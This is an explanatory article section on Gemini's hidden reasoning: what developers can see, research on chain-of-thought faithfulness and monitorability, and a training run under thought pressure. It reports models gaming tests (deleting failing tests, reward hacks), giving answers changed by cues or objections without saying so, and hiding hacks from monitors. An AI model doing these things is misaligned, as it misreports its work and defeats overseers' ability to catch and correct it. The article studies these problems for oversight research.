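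### What developers can see now

According to its current documentation, which covers models up to Gemini 3.8 Flash, Google offers developers a summary of the thoughts, a signature they can't read and a count of the thought tokens. The API leaves out the summary unless a developer requests it. Even then, it may return only a signature, for instance when the model did too little thinking to summarise or when the thought was an image. In the newer version of the API, Google's servers store the conversation and handle the signatures by default. Developers who keep their own record of the conversation instead must send back every block of thoughts exactly as they received it.

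Google still recommends reading the summaries carefully when a model gives an unexpected answer, although its staff admitted in 2025 that the summaries weren't detailed enough for this. The summaries may have improved since.

Google does not appear to have restored access to the raw thoughts. The only hint that it has is in Google Cloud's 2026 documentation, which describes Agent Studio as showing the full thinking process. But in the 2025 version of the same page, Google Cloud told customers they could open a panel to see the model's "summarized thought process", so the new wording probably refers to the same summaries.

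## Do the thoughts show how the model reached its answer?

The developers who wanted Gemini's raw thoughts back treated them as a record of how the model had reached its answer. Whether they were right depends on faithfulness, the degree to which a chain of thought shows what actually produced the answer. A related property is monitorability, the degree to which an overseer can detect a model's misbehaviour, here by reading its thoughts. Because Google now shows only summaries, it also matters whether they keep the parts of the thoughts that a reader needs.

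Suppose a company asks a Gemini model to repair a program that fails a test, and the model deletes the test, writing in its thoughts, "this test is out of date, so I'll remove it". If it actually deleted the test because training had rewarded deleting tests, the thoughts would be unfaithful, but an overseer who read them would still catch the deletion. A summary that read "resolving the failing test" would hide it. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) treats monitorability as a more concrete goal than faithfulness. It proposes measuring whether a reader can follow the text (legibility) and whether the text contains the reasoning behind the answer (coverage).

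### The argument that thoughts explain nothing

Kambhampati, the Arizona State professor who commented on Google's summaries, doubts that the raw thoughts were a window into the model in the first place. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that the training of reasoning models typically rewards correct final answers and ignores the text before them. Such training favours any text that makes a correct answer more likely, whether or not a person could follow it as an argument. They suggest regarding the thoughts as an addition to the prompt. If T is the task and A is the added text, A is useful when

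P(the model solves T, given T and A) > P(the model solves T, given T alone).

Nothing in this condition requires A to be true, or even to be language.

*Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, 2025) takes its main evidence from mazes. It describes training transformers from scratch on examples that each contained a maze, a log of the steps that a formal solver took, and the solution. The solver was A*, a standard search algorithm. Because A* follows fixed rules, a program can check every step of the logs that the trained models write, which is very hard to do for pages of free-form English. Even models trained only on correct logs sometimes wrote an invalid log and then gave the right path.

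Other models learned from swapped logs, which belonged to different mazes. They performed about as well as the models trained on correct logs, and better on problems unlike those in training. Accuracy dipped only when the training set mixed correct and swapped logs, which suggests that consistency in the logs mattered more than meaning. Reinforcement learning then made the swapped-log models more accurate, but the logs they produced remained mostly invalid.

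Kambhampati's group found something similar in Llama and Qwen models, which had already learned from ordinary text. When the group trained them to answer questions, examples with incorrect intermediate steps and correct answers worked even better than examples with correct steps. The length of the intermediate text was also a poor guide to a problem's difficulty. A model trained on complex mazes often wrote extremely long logs for a grid with no walls and still failed to cross it.

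So training can produce text that helps a model without showing how it reached its answer. It is harder to say whether this has happened in Gemini. The maze models were never trained on English, whereas Gemini was trained on a vast amount of human writing, in which the steps usually do bear on the conclusion. Wei and colleagues' result also counts against a sweeping version of the argument, since rows of dots didn't help a model that hadn't been trained to use meaningless text. The Llama and Qwen results are closer to Gemini's case, but in those experiments the researchers deliberately supplied the false steps.

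### Why reading them still helped developers

Developers found many errors by reading the thoughts, which suggests that the thoughts explain at least something about the answer. A developer might notice that a requirement is misstated in the thoughts, correct the prompt and run it again. If the answer improved, the diagnosis was useful, even if most of the remaining text was padding. The second run tests the diagnosis, and a developer can do it without any theory of what the thoughts are.

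Kambhampati and colleagues can accept this. They agree that people may find some passages interpretable, but they say this may be accidental and warn users not to trust an answer because of it. The forum posts don't show how dependable the method was, because nobody there counted how often a plausible diagnosis didn't help.

Kambhampati also told VentureBeat that most users "can't make out anything" from raw thoughts, and that DeepSeek-R1 wrote 30 pages on a simple planning problem. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) gives some support for this. People who tried to diagnose errors in reasoning text found it too long and repetitive, and they struggled to connect premises to conclusions when the text contained self-corrections. They fell back on web searches and their own knowledge. The developers on Google's forum had an advantage because they had written the prompts and knew what they were looking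 for.

Their experience is good evidence that thoughts can reveal a misread instruction, but much weaker evidence that the thoughts gave Gemini's candid opinion of their work, as some of them believed.

### What happened when researchers tested Gemini

Flash Thinking was one of the first reasoning models tested for faithfulness. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, gave it questions from MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. They then asked each question again with a cue that favoured a particular option, such as "A Stanford Professor thinks the answer is D", and kept only the cases in which the model switched to that option. A second language model judged whether the chain of thought described the cue's effect on the answer, which required more than repeating the cue.

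| Cue | Flash Thinking described its effect | Best result from a model without thinking |
|---|---|---|
| A Stanford professor's opinion | 68% | 13% |
| A worked example with the wrong answer | 49% | 2% |
| A long argument for one option | 47% | 2% |
| A black square beside one option | 35% | 3% |
| An answer inserted as if the model had already given it | 0% | 0% |
| A user who objects and asks "Are you sure?" | Near 0% | Near 0% |

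In one case, Flash Thinking wrote "Let's work backward from the professor's answer". Thinking models were far better than the others at acknowledging the first four cues, but the last row is probably the most relevant to ordinary use, because people often object to a chatbot's answer. In that test, the model changed its answer after an objection and almost never wrote that the objection was the reason. Chua and Evans speculated that training had made some influences more acceptable to mention than others.

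The exact percentages are uncertain because changing the judge's instructions raised or lowered them for all models, though it did not favour the thinking models. The models also switched answers 1% to 5% of the time without any cue, and roughly 10% to 30% of the time with one, so a few of the silent switches probably had causes other than the cue.

Chua and Evans also investigated why models without thinking did so badly. Developers had often trained those models with a reward model, which scores the whole response, including any reasoning in it. Chua and Evans used GPT-4o in place of such a reward model to rate pairs of Flash Thinking responses. Both responses in a pair reached the same answer, so a system that scored only the final answer would have scored them equally. Excluding draws, GPT-4o rated the response that concealed the cue higher 63% of the time.

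Planted cues are artificial, so Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for unfaithful reasoning without them. The team, which included three Google DeepMind employees, wrote 4,834 pairs of questions that differed only in the order of the things compared, and collected ten responses to each question. One pair asked whether the Ajay River, in India, is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, and whether the salt flat is south of the river. The correct answers are no and yes.

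With extra sampling, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered no to the first question in 198 of 200 attempts, reasoning correctly that India is in the Northern Hemisphere and Argentina in the Southern. It also answered no to the second question in 126 of 200 attempts, often arguing that "south of" means little for places on different continents. Each argument looks reasonable alone, but a model that relied on the hemisphere argument would have answered yes to the second question.

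Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair of questions as unfaithful if accuracy on the two differed by at least 50 percentage points and the errors matched a general bias towards yes or no on questions of that type. Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was not a thinking model, was unfaithful on 6.54% of pairs, Gemini 2.5 Flash on 2.17% and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 0.14% (seven pairs). All seven remained unfaithful when the researchers collected more responses.

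Some of these unfaithful pairs might be errors rather than rationalisations, because a different wording could lead a model to recall different facts. That can't explain cases like the Ajay River, where the facts stay the same but the argument changes. Gemini 2.5 Flash changed its argument in 76% of its unfaithful pairs. But its overall rate of unfaithful pairs fell from 2.17% to 1.03% when the researchers let it answer "N/A", so forcing a choice caused part of the effect. They also estimated that about 2% of their pairs were still ambiguous, which is large compared with these rates.

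The low rate for Gemini 2.5 Pro may reveal little about its hidden thoughts. Google never offered Gemini 2.5's raw thoughts through the API, and the researchers' prompt asked every model to reason step by step before answering, so the text they judged was probably reasoning in Gemini's visible reply.

More thinking did not always make models more faithful. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet was unfaithful on 0.04% of pairs with a budget of 1,024 tokens and on 0.25% with 64,000. On some questions, it declined to answer for lack of information when its budget was small, but invented reasons for a yes or no when its budget was large.

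The 0.14% figure is not directly comparable with the results for Flash Thinking, and it does not show that Google had nearly solved the problem. Chua and Evans counted only the cases in which a cue had changed the answer. Arcuschin and colleagues counted every pair, including the large majority in which nothing seems to have pulled the model towards a wrong answer. They concluded that a chain of thought is more useful for finding reasons to distrust an answer than for certifying that it is right.

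### What a summary may lose

Summaries add another step between the model's computation and the reader. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) warns that a summary may leave out hedging, backtracking and self-correction, and make the reasoning look more coherent than it was, but the paper's experiments did not cover providers' summaries. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) found that summaries for Claude models were about a fifth as long as the hidden reasoning, and that summaries for Claude and GPT models sometimes misstated it.

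Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested how this affects readers. They showed high-school graduates eight problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam with DeepSeek-R1's answers, half of which were wrong, and paid a bonus for correctly judging whether each answer was right. One group of 25 saw only the answers. Other groups of 25 also saw R1's full reasoning, a summary of it by GPT-4o-mini, or arguments for and against the answer.

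| What people saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Judged correctly overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| Summary | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

The full reasoning did about four percentage points better than the summary overall, but with some 200 judgements in each group, a gap of that size could easily be chance. The full reasoning also did not help people reject wrong answers. Kambhampati and colleagues cite this study as evidence that reasoning text makes people more likely to accept wrong answers than the answer alone does, but the study's figures, 54.0% and 54.2%, do not support that.

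Readers' impressions were no guide to quality. They rated the full reasoning as helpful for understanding how the AI reached its answer in 56.5% of cases and the summary in 64.0%. They gave the highest rating, 83.0%, to one-sided defences of the answer, which another model had written afterwards. Kambhampati had made the related point to VentureBeat that a teacher may solve a problem with many false starts and then explain it in whatever way helps the students most.

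In *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), Algaba and colleagues found that the reader's strength and access to the prompt affected how much summaries and full reasoning helped the reader predict whether an answer was correct.

Nobody appears to have published a comparison of Gemini's summaries with its raw thoughts. Such a comparison would be difficult for outsiders to make, because Google removed the raw thoughts from AI Studio when it introduced the summaries.

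### Useful to overseers, but fragile

In July 2025, two months after Google made that change, a large group of researchers urged AI companies to keep chains of thought readable (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025, *Chain of Thought Monitorability*). The group included staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, among them Shane Legg, Anca Dragan, Rohin Shah and Neel Nanda. The researchers proposed that an automated monitor read a model's thoughts and flag suspicious ones, so that the company could block an action or examine it more closely.

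They gave two reasons why this might work. First, information in a transformer moves only upwards through the layers during a forward pass. A result from the top layers can reach the bottom layers again only as a written token, which the next pass reads. A long enough sequence of dependent steps therefore has to pass through the text, and a model that needed such a sequence to plan a serious attack would have to write some of it down. Second, models often write down their intentions even when they don't need to, with phrases such as "Let's hack".

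Neither reason is a guarantee. A model might give words a private meaning or write down only the innocent part of its reasoning, and some harmful actions take little planning. Korbak and colleagues expected today's models to use words much as people do because they first learned from human text. They differ most from Kambhampati and colleagues on this point. Kambhampati and colleagues would let models use any intermediate text that raises accuracy, even if it no longer resembles language, and would base trust on checking the solution itself. That works well for a maze but is less useful when an agent has carried out hundreds of actions and nobody has a program that can check them all.

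Korbak and colleagues called the opportunity fragile because ordinary development decisions could destroy it. Further reinforcement learning might cause the text to drift from readable English. New kinds of model might reason internally without writing anything. A company might also train the thoughts directly, for example to make them shorter or less offensive, and so teach the model to produce thoughts that look good. Korbak and colleagues asked companies to measure how well their models' thoughts can be monitored, publish the results and consider them when deciding whether to release a model.

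They made no recommendation on whether users should see the thoughts. Showing them would let users report problems, but could also pressure a company to train the thoughts to "look safe", for legal reasons or to protect its reputation. By that reasoning, hiding Gemini's raw thoughts might help keep them informative for Google's own monitors, though Google did not give that reason to the developers who complained.

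### Training pressure in Gemini 4

Google later measured the danger that Korbak and colleagues had described. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers a small training run, separate from the production model, that put pressure on the thoughts. Vincent Cheng quoted the passage on the forum LessWrong. Google looked at reward hacks, in which a model exploits a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task, such as by deleting a failing test. The share of reward hacks that the model did not mention in its thoughts rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without thought visibility, presumably meaning that the scoring process could not see the thoughts, the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before.

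An overseer who relied on the thoughts would have missed about 11 of every 100 hacks at first and 36 by the end. The pressure on the thoughts was probably responsible, because reinforcement learning without it had no such effect in the second run. The experiment was small and does not establish how often the released Gemini 4 models leave such things out. Still, it is more direct evidence than the preference Chua and Evans found in GPT-4o, because here the training changed what a model wrote.

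A company can also apply this pressure by accident. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists cases in which developers graded the chain of thought without noticing, and others in which training on the final answer altered the thoughts because the same model writes both. The paper adds that rewards can also create this pressure when they poorly match what the developers wanted.

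Evidence on other companies' models is mixed. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that current reasoning models struggled to control their chains of thought, even when told they were being monitored. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has been less reassuring. In May, AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* drew on 25 expert interviews to examine how oversight might deteriorate. In July, AISI reported that every model it had tested for cheating on tasks had attempted to cheat. The models often did not reason about the cheating in their chains of thought, and did not reliably report it when asked. When the reasoning is missing, an overseer would have to detect the cheating from the model's actions, because even the raw thoughts would not mention it.
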